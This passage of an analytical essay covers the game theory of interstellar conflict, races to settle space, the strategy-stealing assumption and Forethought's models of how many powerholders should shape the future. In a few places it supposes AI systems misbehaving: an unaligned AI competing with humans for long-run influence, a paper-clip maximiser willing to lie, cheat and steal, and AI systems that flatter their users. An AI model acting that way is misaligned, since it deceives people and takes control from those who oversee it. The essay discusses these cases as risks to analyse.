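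Ćirković is more convincing about plunder. If an army crossed interstellar space to steal resources, the defenders could destroy most of them before the army captured them. The attackers could go to an empty star instead. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even if people had settled 99% of them, a billion would still be free. He thinks wars of conversion would be rare for a similar reason. Sending a message takes far fewer resources than sending a fleet, and he compares this to how religions now spread through televangelists rather than crusades.

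Danaher goes further and argues that isolation would make war less likely. Settlements that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to quarrel about, and he asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. A crowded Earth with limited resources seems more dangerous to him. He also warns that people who treat remote possibilities of disaster as reasons for drastic action are the most likely to strike first.

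These arguments apply well to competition for resources, but only partly to fear. Neighbours 200 light years away have no use for our water, but we would still have some reason to fear them if they could destroy us and we couldn't find out what they wanted. Isolation removes some reasons to attack, but whether an attack is still possible depends on the weapons.

### Near and far settlements

Ćirković also objects that Torres treats all settlement of space as one thing. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer than they do now. He thinks only delays of thousands or millions of years would have the effects Torres describes.

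The comparison with past empires seems too generous. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can rule places that messages can reach within about three months and armies within about six. Only settlements in our own solar system are within the limit for messages.

| Destination | One-way time for a radio message | Within three months? |
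|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | Yes |
| Neptune | About 4 hours | Yes |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | No |
| Gliese 581 | 20.4 years | No |
| Far side of the Milky Way | Tens of thousands of years | No |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | No |

So Ćirković is right about Mars, and Torres is right that no central government could police even the nearest stars in the usual way. Long lives might help, because an official who lived for 10,000 years could wait for a reply, but help that took eight years to arrive would still be too late for a victim.

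Groups close enough together to be governed can still go to war, as they do on Earth. Gottlieb illustrates this with the *Expanse* novels, in which people born in the asteroid belt differ physically from people born on Earth and don't want Earth to rule them, and some of them eventually bombard it with asteroids. Deudney expects this kind of war within the solar system. But Gottlieb points out that defenders with bases across the solar system could also reach dangerous asteroids sooner, so settlement might increase the risk of deliberate strikes and still reduce the total risk.

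Settling space should be compared with what would happen if everyone stayed on Earth. Gottlieb and Ćirković expect people to alter their bodies and minds whether or not they settle space. If they do it on Earth, the resulting groups will live within easy reach of each other. Ćirković also argues that the case against diversity in space would justify repression on Earth.

Settlement also lowers the risk of extinction, by an amount that depends on how much of that risk is shared. Suppose Earth alone has a 10% chance of destruction over some period, including 2 percentage points from dangers that would reach every settlement, such as a hostile AI. With three self-sufficient settlements that each face the same local dangers independently, the chance of losing all three is about 2.05%, because settlement removes nearly all the local risk but none of the shared risk. In this example, settlement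 would make extinction more likely only if it added more than about 8 percentage points of new shared risk, for instance from a war that reached everyone.

Nobody knows whether it would add that much. Gottlieb tentatively concludes that we should colonise space, but his answer depends on several uncertain assumptions about facts and ethics. Ćirković is more certain, and adds that if there are aliens, humans who stay on Earth would leave the universe to them and be an easy target. This matters only if aliens exist within reach, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely.

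### Why different aims need not mean war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way to divide those things that both sides prefer to fighting. Fear and disagreement therefore don't explain why both would choose a war that leaves them worse off.

Suppose two equal powers, Red and Blue, want the same star system. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would use up resources worth 10% of the system's value on each side. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40% of the system's value to each, so both do better under any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

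In general, if Red wins with probability p and the war costs Red and Blue the shares c_R and c_B, then Red's share x will satisfy both of them if

p − c_R ≤ x ≤ p + c_B

The width of this range is c_R + c_B, the two sides' combined losses from war. It doesn't depend on what either side wants the star system for. If Red wanted to build cathedrals and Blue wanted to make paper clips, they could still draw a border. The balance of power determines where the range lies. If Red had a 90% chance of winning, it would accept no less than 80% and might get everything, so a peaceful deal would be unfair.

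Now suppose Red enjoys fighting and values that enjoyment at 25% of the prize. War is then worth 50 − 10 + 25 = 65% to Red, so Red demands at least that much, while Blue still demands at least 40%. These demands add up to 105%, so no division can satisfy both. The same would happen if Red hated Blue enough to give up a quarter of the prize to see it destroyed. A love of war or a hatred of others can rule out a deal, but most differences in values don't.

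### When bargaining fails

But countries that dislike war still fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they don't settle on a deal that both would prefer to war. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both.

Suppose Red thinks it equally likely that Blue is its equal or that Blue is much stronger, with an 80% chance of winning. An equal Blue would accept 40% of the prize, while a stronger one would insist on 70%. Red has two sensible offers:

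- If it offers 70%, Blue accepts in either case, and Red keeps 30%.
- If it offers 40%, an equal Blue accepts and Red keeps 60%. A stronger Blue fights, and the war is worth 20 − 10 = 10% to Red. Red's average is 35%.

The low offer is better for Red on average, but it leads to war half the time. A strong Blue can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because an equal Blue would make the same announcement.

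Distance would make this problem worse. If an economy doubles every five years, an observer 20 light years away sees it at one sixteenth of its present size. Even perfect telescopes can't remove that delay, though a rival that knew the usual growth rate could correct for it.

Fearon's other main answer was that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose the star system produces the same income in each of ten centuries, and the winner of a war takes all the income from then on. Red and Blue are equal now, but after the first century Blue will have a 90% chance of winning. If Red attacks now, it can expect 40% of the total, or four centuries' worth of income. If Red waits, Blue might give it all the first century's income. But after that Blue would accept no less than 80%, so Red would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 centuries' worth.

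Red therefore does better by attacking, even though it knows everything about Blue and takes no pleasure in war. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, which would give each of them five centuries' worth of income, but Blue can't guarantee that it will honour the split once it is stronger. A small settlement that grows quickly could be in Blue's position, and the pre-emptive strikes that Torres fears make the most sense in cases like this.

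The essay is less convincing when it says that threats of retaliation fail unless the victim can identify its attacker with high reliability. Suppose Red has resources worth 100 and could gain another 20 by destroying a neighbour, but would lose everything if someone punished it. Red gains on average by attacking only if the chance of punishment is below one in six. But if Red thought waiting carried a 50% chance of being destroyed, waiting would be worth only 50, and attacking would be the better choice as long as the chance of punishment was below about 58%. So a small chance of punishment may be enough to deter an agent that only wants more resources, but not one that fears it will be destroyed.

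Advanced technology could reduce both of Fearon's problems. If AI systems can read each other's minds, as Millidge suggested, they could verify each other's strength and intentions. Carlsmith reports a common hope that better technology will also make commitments more credible. But inspection results sent between stars would be years out of date when they arrived, unless the inspected system couldn't change in the meantime.

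### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can waste or ruin the future, and thinks people too often confuse them. One is a negative-sum race, in which all the competitors end up worse off than under some available alternative. In one of his examples, from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), each party burns huge amounts of resources to settle the universe before the others, although all of them would prefer to go more slowly. Arms races are another example.

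Suppose Red and Blue can settle a galaxy with resources worth 100. If both go slowly, they get 50 each. If both race, each still takes 50 but burns 40 on the way and keeps 10. If only Red races, it takes 95, burns 35 and keeps 60, and Blue gets 5.

| | Blue goes slowly | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| Red goes slowly | Red 50, Blue 50 | Red 5, Blue 60 |
| Red races | Red 60, Blue 5 | Red 10, Blue 10 |

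Red and Blue each keep more by racing, whatever the other does. Without an agreement, both will probably race and keep 10 each instead of 50. But both want an agreement to avoid this waste, so the difficulty is practical. If each could verify that the other was keeping to the agreement, both would have every reason to sign. This is why Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

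Competition can also favour some values even when no one falls into this kind of trap, if the strategy-stealing assumption is false. Carlsmith describes this assumption as the claim that agents with good values have no inherent competitive disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that others use.

Carlsmith thought that the term came from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano made a narrower claim about groups of similar size. He claimed that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one that doesn't share human goals) uses to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can use later for whatever they decide they want.

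The argument for Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption relies on symmetry. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%, the humans can divide into 99 groups that each have as many resources as the AI. If each group does as well as the AI, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. The argument is therefore about keeping one's share, and it gives no reason to expect good values to prevail if the agents who hold them start with almost nothing. Christiano considered the assumption a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail.

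One of these ways involves bargaining. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose if anyone carries out the threat. In the example of Red and Blue, this is like a war in which one side would lose almost nothing and the other everything. Both sides would then accept a very wide range of deals, so peace is possible, but the reckless side can demand most of the gains.

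Carlsmith adds several other cases:

- Moral constraints: a paper clip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent isn't.
- Harmful methods: the most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a cost and its rival doesn't.
- Vulnerable dependants: agents that care about biological humans have to protect them, and their enemies can use those humans as hostages.
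- Unequal persuasion: it may be easier to convert people to some values than to others.
- Less reflection: agents that don't stop to consider whether they are making a mistake can act sooner.

The other side can have disadvantages too. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be as vulnerable as human bodies. A liar may be unable to find anyone who will make agreements with it. Carlsmith admits that his case is partly a "cheat", because he can look through every possible value system for one that would beat good values. It would be surprising if none existed, but such a system matters only if it appears and gains enough power to compete.

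### Can anyone bargain with locusts?

Carlsmith worries most about locust-like agents, which consume resources for the sake of it. Suppose that burning most of a galaxy would let its owner travel 1% faster to the next one. At half the speed of light, the journey from here to Andromeda takes about five million years, so the owner would arrive about 50,000 years earlier. An agent that wanted paper clips would hate to burn a galaxy that it could turn into paper clips, and would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should do so, but a locust would like burning it.

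Red and Blue would normally both rather not burn fuel in their race. But if Red is a locust, it doesn't mind burning fuel, so a pact to go slowly offers it very little. An arms race has the same problem, because locusts are happy to build weapons. Carlsmith concludes that good agents can't solve this problem through coordination, and that refusing to race as a gesture of cooperation would be pointless, since a locust won't do the same.

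This seems right about waste, but it doesn't follow that locusts would reject every deal. A locust that wanted to consume as much as possible in total would have a reason to respect a border if crossing it meant losing ships and territory. It would burn everything on its own side, but the other side could survive. A border wouldn't stop a locust that valued conquest itself or expected to win easily later. So a lot depends on how much the locust would lose by attacking.

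### Does defence beat attack?

A settlement can protect itself without knowing its neighbours' values if attackers usually lose. But even peaceful powers may fight when attacking usually succeeds. Suppose Red and Blue can each strike first but are otherwise equal, and, as before, each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize in a war. The table shows how much each must receive to prefer a deal to a surprise attack.

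| Chance that the side that strikes first wins | Value of striking first | Total that both demand | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| 60% | 50% | 100% | Only an exactly even split |
| 75% | 65% | 130% | No |

When a surprise attack succeeds 75% of the time, each side demands 65%, just as the power that enjoyed fighting did. Neither side wants war, but they can't trust each other not to attack. This is another of the commitment problems Fearon described.

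Ćirković thinks that defenders of a star system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supplies and concentrating their forces. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins in most respects at perhaps 80%. By that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was surprised at how often people tell him they are confident that defence wins. He doesn't claim that attack wins, and says he is no expert on the physics of colonisation. Ćirković acknowledges that no serious strategic studies of interstellar war exist, so the 80% is an informed guess at best.

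The arguments for defence are also stronger against conquest than against destruction, because an invading army needs supplies and a fast projectile doesn't. Suppose an attacker 10 light years away launches a projectile at a quarter of the speed of light. It takes 40 years to arrive, but the light from its launch arrives after 10, so a defender who sees the launch has 30 years to prepare. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 37 days. Defenders could spread out among many small habitats, so that some would survive and could retaliate. The civilisation might then be very hard to eliminate, even though each habitat was easy to destroy.

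Strong defences also make it more important to arrive first, because whoever settles a galaxy will probably keep it. The 20% estimate doesn't account for this. Suppose locusts reach half of the galaxies before anyone else, because they don't stop to reflect or save fuel. Agents with good values keep the other half if defence wins, but lose everything if attack wins. With an 80% chance that defence wins, their expected loss is 60%. The commenter separately listed a rush to launch space probes as another way cautious agents could lose.

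Defence can therefore reduce the danger of war while making a race more likely. A treaty that divided the galaxies before anyone set out would remove much of the reason to hurry, but only for parties that would keep to it. The commenter agreed with Carlsmith that serious precautions against locusts are needed wherever defence isn't known to be strong enough.

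## How many value systems should share power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to work out how many parties should bargain over the future, from two powers to eight billion people. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the long-term future. It worries that AI will leave very few people with a say in that future. A small group might use AI to seize power, or automation might shift wealth towards people who already own a lot of capital.

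The analysis counts "powerholders", people whose values help decide how the future's resources are used. If powerholders differ from each other about as much as two randomly chosen people do today, Forethought estimates that the best number of them is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Forethought admits that the inputs to this estimate are mostly guesses, so the models are more useful for showing what the best number depends on than for estimating it.

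### Would one ruler be enough?

The number of powerholders would hardly matter if everyone who thought for long enough reached the correct values and acted on them. Will MacAskill has been surprised by how many people believe something like this, and so think that even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of going nearly as well as possible. He and Fin Moorhouse argue against this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*.

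People now agree about a lot, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think this agreement will last. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people with different goals can all favour them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only people getting what they want will both support a cure for malaria. With much better technology, the first might want to turn people into blissful beings with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a disaster.

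People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and more of it could widen small differences between them, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

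Past moral progress is also limited evidence. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do. People might design digital minds that never complain, however badly their owners treat them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is that people may not end up pursuing the same values, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing draws people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who agree that pleasure is the only good would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

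Greater wealth may not make people much more generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, but give away only about $50 billion a year. People might give more once they have everything they want for themselves, but they may want endless amounts of something selfish, such as galaxies to collect.

This is a strong case against everyone agreeing exactly, but a weaker one against rough agreement, which would be enough if many different futures were nearly as good as the best one.

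### One good actor among many

Suppose instead that only a few people end up with the right values and a strong desire to act on them. Forethought calls them "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term for people devoted to helping others. In its model, which it credits to MacAskill, they want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as many resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers" might want a happy Milky Way but care little about anything beyond it.

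Now imagine an auction of the galaxies. Easygoers bid up the price of the nearby ones, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the rest. Since nearly all galaxies are far away, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

B / (R + B)

Here B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals, and the fraction is zero if there are no bodhisattvas. With three bodhisattvas and two rivals, the fraction would be 60%, even if there were also a million easygoers.

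If each of N powerholders has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the expected value is

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that anyone wants the distant galaxies, and p / (p + q) is the share that bodhisattvas get on average if someone does. If each type makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value is about 0.09 with 1,000 powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.50 with a million. Adding powerholders helps at first because one may be the first bodhisattva, but later ones are as likely to be rivals as bodhisattvas, so the average stops rising.

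If rivals were ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, the expected value would be 0.06 with 1,000 powerholders and could never exceed 0.09. Forethought's estimate for bodhisattvas ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. It is the product of three guesses: the share of people who are strongly committed to doing good, the share of those who reflect well, and the share of those who started with the right intuitions. This range is too wide to work out the best number of powerholders from the model, but the model does show why the first few thousand could matter much more than the next few million.

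The model also assumes that each powerholder is a separate draw from humanity. But people who seize power together are likely to have similar backgrounds and views. If 1,000 employees of an AI company took over but held only ten distinct sets of values among them, the expected value would be about 0.001 instead of 0.09. Forethought considers this similarity an especially serious problem for small groups. It adds that many ways of concentrating power, such as coups, tend to select people with worse values than average.

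Forethought deliberately left fairness out of the model, which gives a million powerholders the same score as eight billion, although the first arrangement would exclude more than 99.9% of people alive today. Forethought thinks that including fairness would favour sharing power more widely, and its best guess is that the ideal amount of moral diversity is greater than the models' results imply.

### Trading with people who want something else

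The auction is an example of moral trade, in which people make exchanges to improve the world by their own standards. In a smaller example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he agrees to start recycling if she stops littering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral trade is the most likely way to reach a near-best future. Superintelligent AI could help by finding deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

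The auction works so well because easygoers want very little. Trade brings much smaller gains when everyone wants as many resources as possible. Suppose one person owns a galaxy and wants to fill it with pleasure, and another owns a galaxy and wants to fill it with freedom. If they could make both galaxies nearly perfect by both standards, each would get almost twice as much of what they want as they could alone. To get almost a hundred times as much, they would need 98 more galaxy owners and a way to use all the galaxies that was nearly ideal by all 100 standards.

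Similar values can make a deal harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who want to worship different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

Another kind of deal can bring far larger gains. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) describes nobles who care very little about peasants but are vastly richer. Suppose there are 1,000 nobles, a coin does a peasant 100 times as much good as it does a noble, and each noble cares a thousandth as much about a peasant's good as about their own. A noble who gives away a coin loses 1 and gains only 0.1, so nobody gives. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble and gives it to peasants, each noble loses 1 and gains 100, so all the nobles should vote for it.

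Help for the peasants is a moral public good here, meaning something that many people value a little but each will pay for only if the others do too. In general, suppose N people each value a unit of the shared good at m times a unit of their own private project. If everyone moves one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains m × N. The deal is therefore worthwhile for them if

N ≥ 1/m

If people value a shared good at a thousandth as much as their private projects, it takes a group of at least 1,000 to fund it. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that this fraction, m, could lie anywhere from one in a million to 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, 1,000 powerholders could fund half of these shared goods, and a million could fund all of them.

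Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People can buy basic goods for themselves (x), simulations of themselves (y), or flourishing civilisations that everyone values slightly (g). Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
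| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar per person adds $10 billion to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. With fewer than 5 billion people, a dollar from everyone would be worth less to each person than a dollar of simulations, and they would give nothing to the shared good.

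### Who collects the money?

Each person would still prefer that others contribute to the shared good instead. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation, but a single refusal blocks it. If each of 1,000 people is 99.9% likely to sign, there is a 37% chance that all of them do, and with a million people the chance is practically zero. A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is more likely to take effect, but then a single signature hardly ever makes the difference, so people have little reason to sign. Someone with advanced technology might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

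Forethought therefore prefers sharing power widely under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Millions of independent states that couldn't make each other contribute to such goods would be diverse but would miss most of the gains.

Even a single ruler might fund shared goods because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If reality contains a huge number of agents who reason similarly, a ruler's decision to fund a shared good is evidence that many of them will do the same in places the ruler can never reach. The ruler could then have reason to fund a shared good even if they valued it only a millionth as much as a private project. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely these agents' decisions match.

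Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources and each person wants one unit for themselves before anything else. A single ruler would spend 999 on the shared good, but 100 people sharing power would spend at most 900. If people always give away a fixed fraction of their wealth, as many seem to do today, neither spreading power nor helping them coordinate makes any difference.

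A deal's value also depends on what it funds. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave most of space empty. They might also prefer a deal among fewer people. Somebody who values their nation's benefit 100 times as much as a universal good will get more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people.

Forethought suggests that adding people can make such side deals more likely, but its example doesn't show this. In the example, ten people from ten nations value spending on national glory 80% as much as spending on private goods, and spending on universal bliss 11% as much. If all ten fund bliss, each gets 1.1 units of value for every unit they give up, so they choose bliss. With two people from each nation, Forethought expects each pair to fund glory instead. But each person would get only 1.6 per unit from that deal, compared with 2.2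 if all twenty funded bliss, so everyone should still prefer the larger deal if they can make it.

### Learning from equals

Powerholders might also improve each other's values. A dictator may be surrounded only by flatterers, and a close-knit group isn't much better. People with equal power and different views can safely argue with each other. Forethought thinks that most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to tens or hundreds, and that it depends on them talking to each other instead of only to their friends and AI systems that flatter them.

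A larger group is also more likely to include someone who champions a rare but important idea. For example, most people might care only about conscious experience and overlook some other good they would want to pursue if they knew of it. If one in 1,000 powerholders would champion that idea, a group of 100 has a 10% chance of including at least one champion, and a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

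*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few will be real advances, although most will be mistaken. They also think we achieve more when people care intensely about different things, such as curing cancer and helping the homeless.

Forethought expects the benefit from champions to stop growing at about 10,000 powerholders, because at least one of that many would probably be a "superreflector", someone who asks AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions more.

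This seems to be the least certain of the benefits. Early opponents of slavery often had little political power, so a good idea doesn't necessarily need powerful supporters. Forethought replies that powerholders might ignore everyone else, and that people without power might lack the AI needed to develop their ideas or be afraid to press them. These risks make freedom to argue important, but a society could protect that freedom without giving every critic a share of power.

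### One bad actor among many

Forethought's analysis identifies the main danger as the greater chance that a larger group of powerholders will include a "destroyer", one who would ruin the future if they could. A destroyer might start a wasteful race across space because they have locust-like values, or set off the kind of spreading bubble of destruction that Ćirković considered speculative. Even a powerholder who doesn't enjoy destruction might recklessly threaten it to extort resources from the others, and then carry out the threat.

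In the model, one destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. In the table, bodhisattvas and rivals are still 1 in 10,000 each, and destroyers are 1 in 100,000. The last column assumes only a 10% chance that anyone can cause such destruction.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers can always succeed | 10% chance that destruction is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
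| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | Almost 0 | 0.45 |

If destroyers can always succeed, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000, which gives an expected value of 0.41. A million powerholders would include ten destroyers on average, so the future would almost certainly be lost. Forethought guesses that the true rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and concludes that adding people stops being worthwhile at about 10,000.

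But this argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that one destroyer can ruin everything, which Forethought itself thinks is rather unlikely. If there is only a 10% chance that the assumption is true, having a million powerholders reduces the expected value by at most a tenth. The damage may also be limited. If each of ten destroyers could ruin only a thousandth of the universe, together they would ruin about 1% of it. Other powerholders could also protect themselves, for example by refusing to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

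Having a say in how people use resources is different from being able to destroy those resources. Billions of people can vote without being able to launch a nuclear missile. In the model, both abilities count as power, so we can't use it to determine whether a million people could safely share decisions about resources while almost nobody could destroy them.

### Dangerous inventions and mistaken optimists

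Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to take destroyers seriously. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, then among billions of people with ordinary human motives, a few would probably use it, even if it killed them. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

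The danger here comes from everyone who can get the weapon, whether or not they have any say in government. Giving all political power to 1,000 people would not reduce the danger unless they also controlled the weapon.

Removing a real danger may do more harm than leaving it in place. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons from 1% to zero. The government would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If the best achievable future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be the better choice only if it removed a risk above 5%.

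Well-meaning people are also more likely to cause harm when there are many of them and any one can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose releasing the recipe for a virus would be harmful, but each of several well-meaning scientists has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If any one of them can release it, the most optimistic scientist decides for everyone. With eleven scientists judging independently, the chance that somebody releases it is 85%. If they release it only when a majority agrees, the chance is about 0.4%.

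The curse doesn't require different values. All eleven scientists might want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Independent errors, which make a majority vote more reliable, make unilateral action more dangerous. People who share one value system could therefore still do great harm if each could act alone, while people with very different values could avoid the curse by agreeing to act only together.

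AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) describes a danger that comes from differences in values. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would consider the other's future a catastrophe. AI could give some people that much power. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that humans might largely agree after enough reflection, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this.

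This is at least as much a reason to worry about giving one person everything as about how many people share power. If the utilitarian alone gets the universe, the Christian loses everything, whereas a million people sharing it may each get a part, provided none can take the others' shares by force.

### When half the resources bring more than half the value

The case for sharing power also depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose there are two value systems, each with a 50% chance of being right, and only the right one produces anything of value. The table shows the expected value of giving all resources to one system and of splitting them evenly.

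| How value grows with resources | Everything to one | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As the square root | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| As the square | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If value grows in proportion to resources, splitting the resources equally between two value systems guarantees each half of the possible value. Gambling on all or nothing at even odds gives the same average. If value grows as the square root of resources, half the resources produce 71% of the value, so splitting is better. Splitting is worse if a project needs enormous scale before it achieves much, because neither side will have enough.

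There is some reason to think that additional resources add less and less value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living in peace. Intuitively, it would be wrong to trade this future for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, however good. If a fairly small share of the universe is enough for a future like this, setting aside a share for every plausible value system with diminishing returns would mean giving up very little.

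Trade can produce a similar effect even when value is linear. In the auction with 10,000 powerholders, a single bodhisattva begins with a ten-thousandth of the power but gets half the distant galaxies if there is one rival, and all of them if there is none. Spreading power helps because even a small share can achieve a lot when the right person holds it. But if trade is impossible and value is linear, spreading power among randomly chosen people leaves the average unchanged.

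Threats could reverse this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If 99% of resources produce one unit of good each, and the other 1% is spent carrying out threats that do 100 units of harm each, the total is slightly negative. A world with many value systems has more people who might make threats and more people they could threaten. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that threats that are carried out could ruin the future on most of the moral views they consider, so preventing them would be worth large sacrifices.

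### Aiming for the best or improving what we have

MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5–10% of its possible value on average. His earlier guess was below 1%, and he says the prospect of partial agreement and trade made him more optimistic. He sets aside the risk of futures full of suffering when he explains his optimism.

In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter objects that the *Better Futures* essays leave out futures that are worse than nothing. The commenter expects the future to be neutral on average because our descendants will be so different from us. Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left bad futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them unimportant or very unlikely. He adds that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value could still contain far more joy and freedom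 than the world has had so far.

Another commenter, Rafael, objects to aiming at the best future at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare that future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach, and they think the ship will probably miss it. Rafael would rather improve institutions and moral understanding, so that society keeps getting better wherever it ends up. Moorhouse accepts that it could be a mistake to gamble on the best future, for example by giving someone all the power in the hope that they will use it well. He hopes that the two approaches usually lead to the same choices, and thinks that both give reasons against concentrating power.

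Rafael's answer draws on the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who pointed out that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome. A strong world government could be an example. If the risk from biological weapons were 10% instead of 1%, such a government would clearly be better than doing nothing, but it might lock in its authority and prevent people from ever finding a way to be both safe and free.

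## Can dangerous variation be restricted without suppressing the rest?

A world government strong enough to eliminate biological weapons might never give up its authority, but without one, a single actor might destroy everything. Several proposals try to avoid both outcomes by restricting only a few dangerous variants.

| Arrangement | What it restricts | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
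| A singleton that changes what selection rewards | Traits that would otherwise take over, mostly through taxes | One authority that nobody can overrule | It turns bad and nobody outside can correct it |
| A narrow ban | A few kinds of agent | Whoever can inspect and stop every agent | It misses some, or values drift towards the limit |
| A balance of power | Conquest | Coalitions of the other powers | One power outgrows all the rest before they act |
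| Many communities under thin rules | Invading other communities or holding members by force | Courts, shared customs or a limited central authority | A fast-growing community captures the common institutions |

These can overlap. A narrow ban, for example, needs an enforcer, which could be a singleton or a coalition.

### Changing what selection rewards

Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent workaholics, agents who do nothing but work, from arising. He therefore proposes to keep them from doing better than playful agents, whose lives contain games, friendship and conscious enjoyment. Laws and customs already influence who multiplies, so he thinks it misleading to call this helping the unfit.

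A government could ban the most efficient ways of working, such as handing over most of one's mind to specialised modules. Bostrom thinks a ban would sacrifice too much efficiency, and prefers to tax this outsourcing and subsidise minds that lead worthwhile lives. Under a tax, agents would still use modules for the tasks where they help most.

The tax might be small. Suppose the wealth of playful agents grows by 4% a year and that of workaholics by 5%. If the two groups start equal, the workaholics will be about 120 times as rich after 500 years. Now suppose a government transfers a small share of the workaholics' wealth to the playful agents every year. The last column of the table shows how long an untaxed rival of the same initial size, with only workaholics, would take to become ten times as rich as the taxed society.

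| Yearly tax | Playful agents' long-run share of wealth | Long-run growth | Time until the rival is ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | Never |
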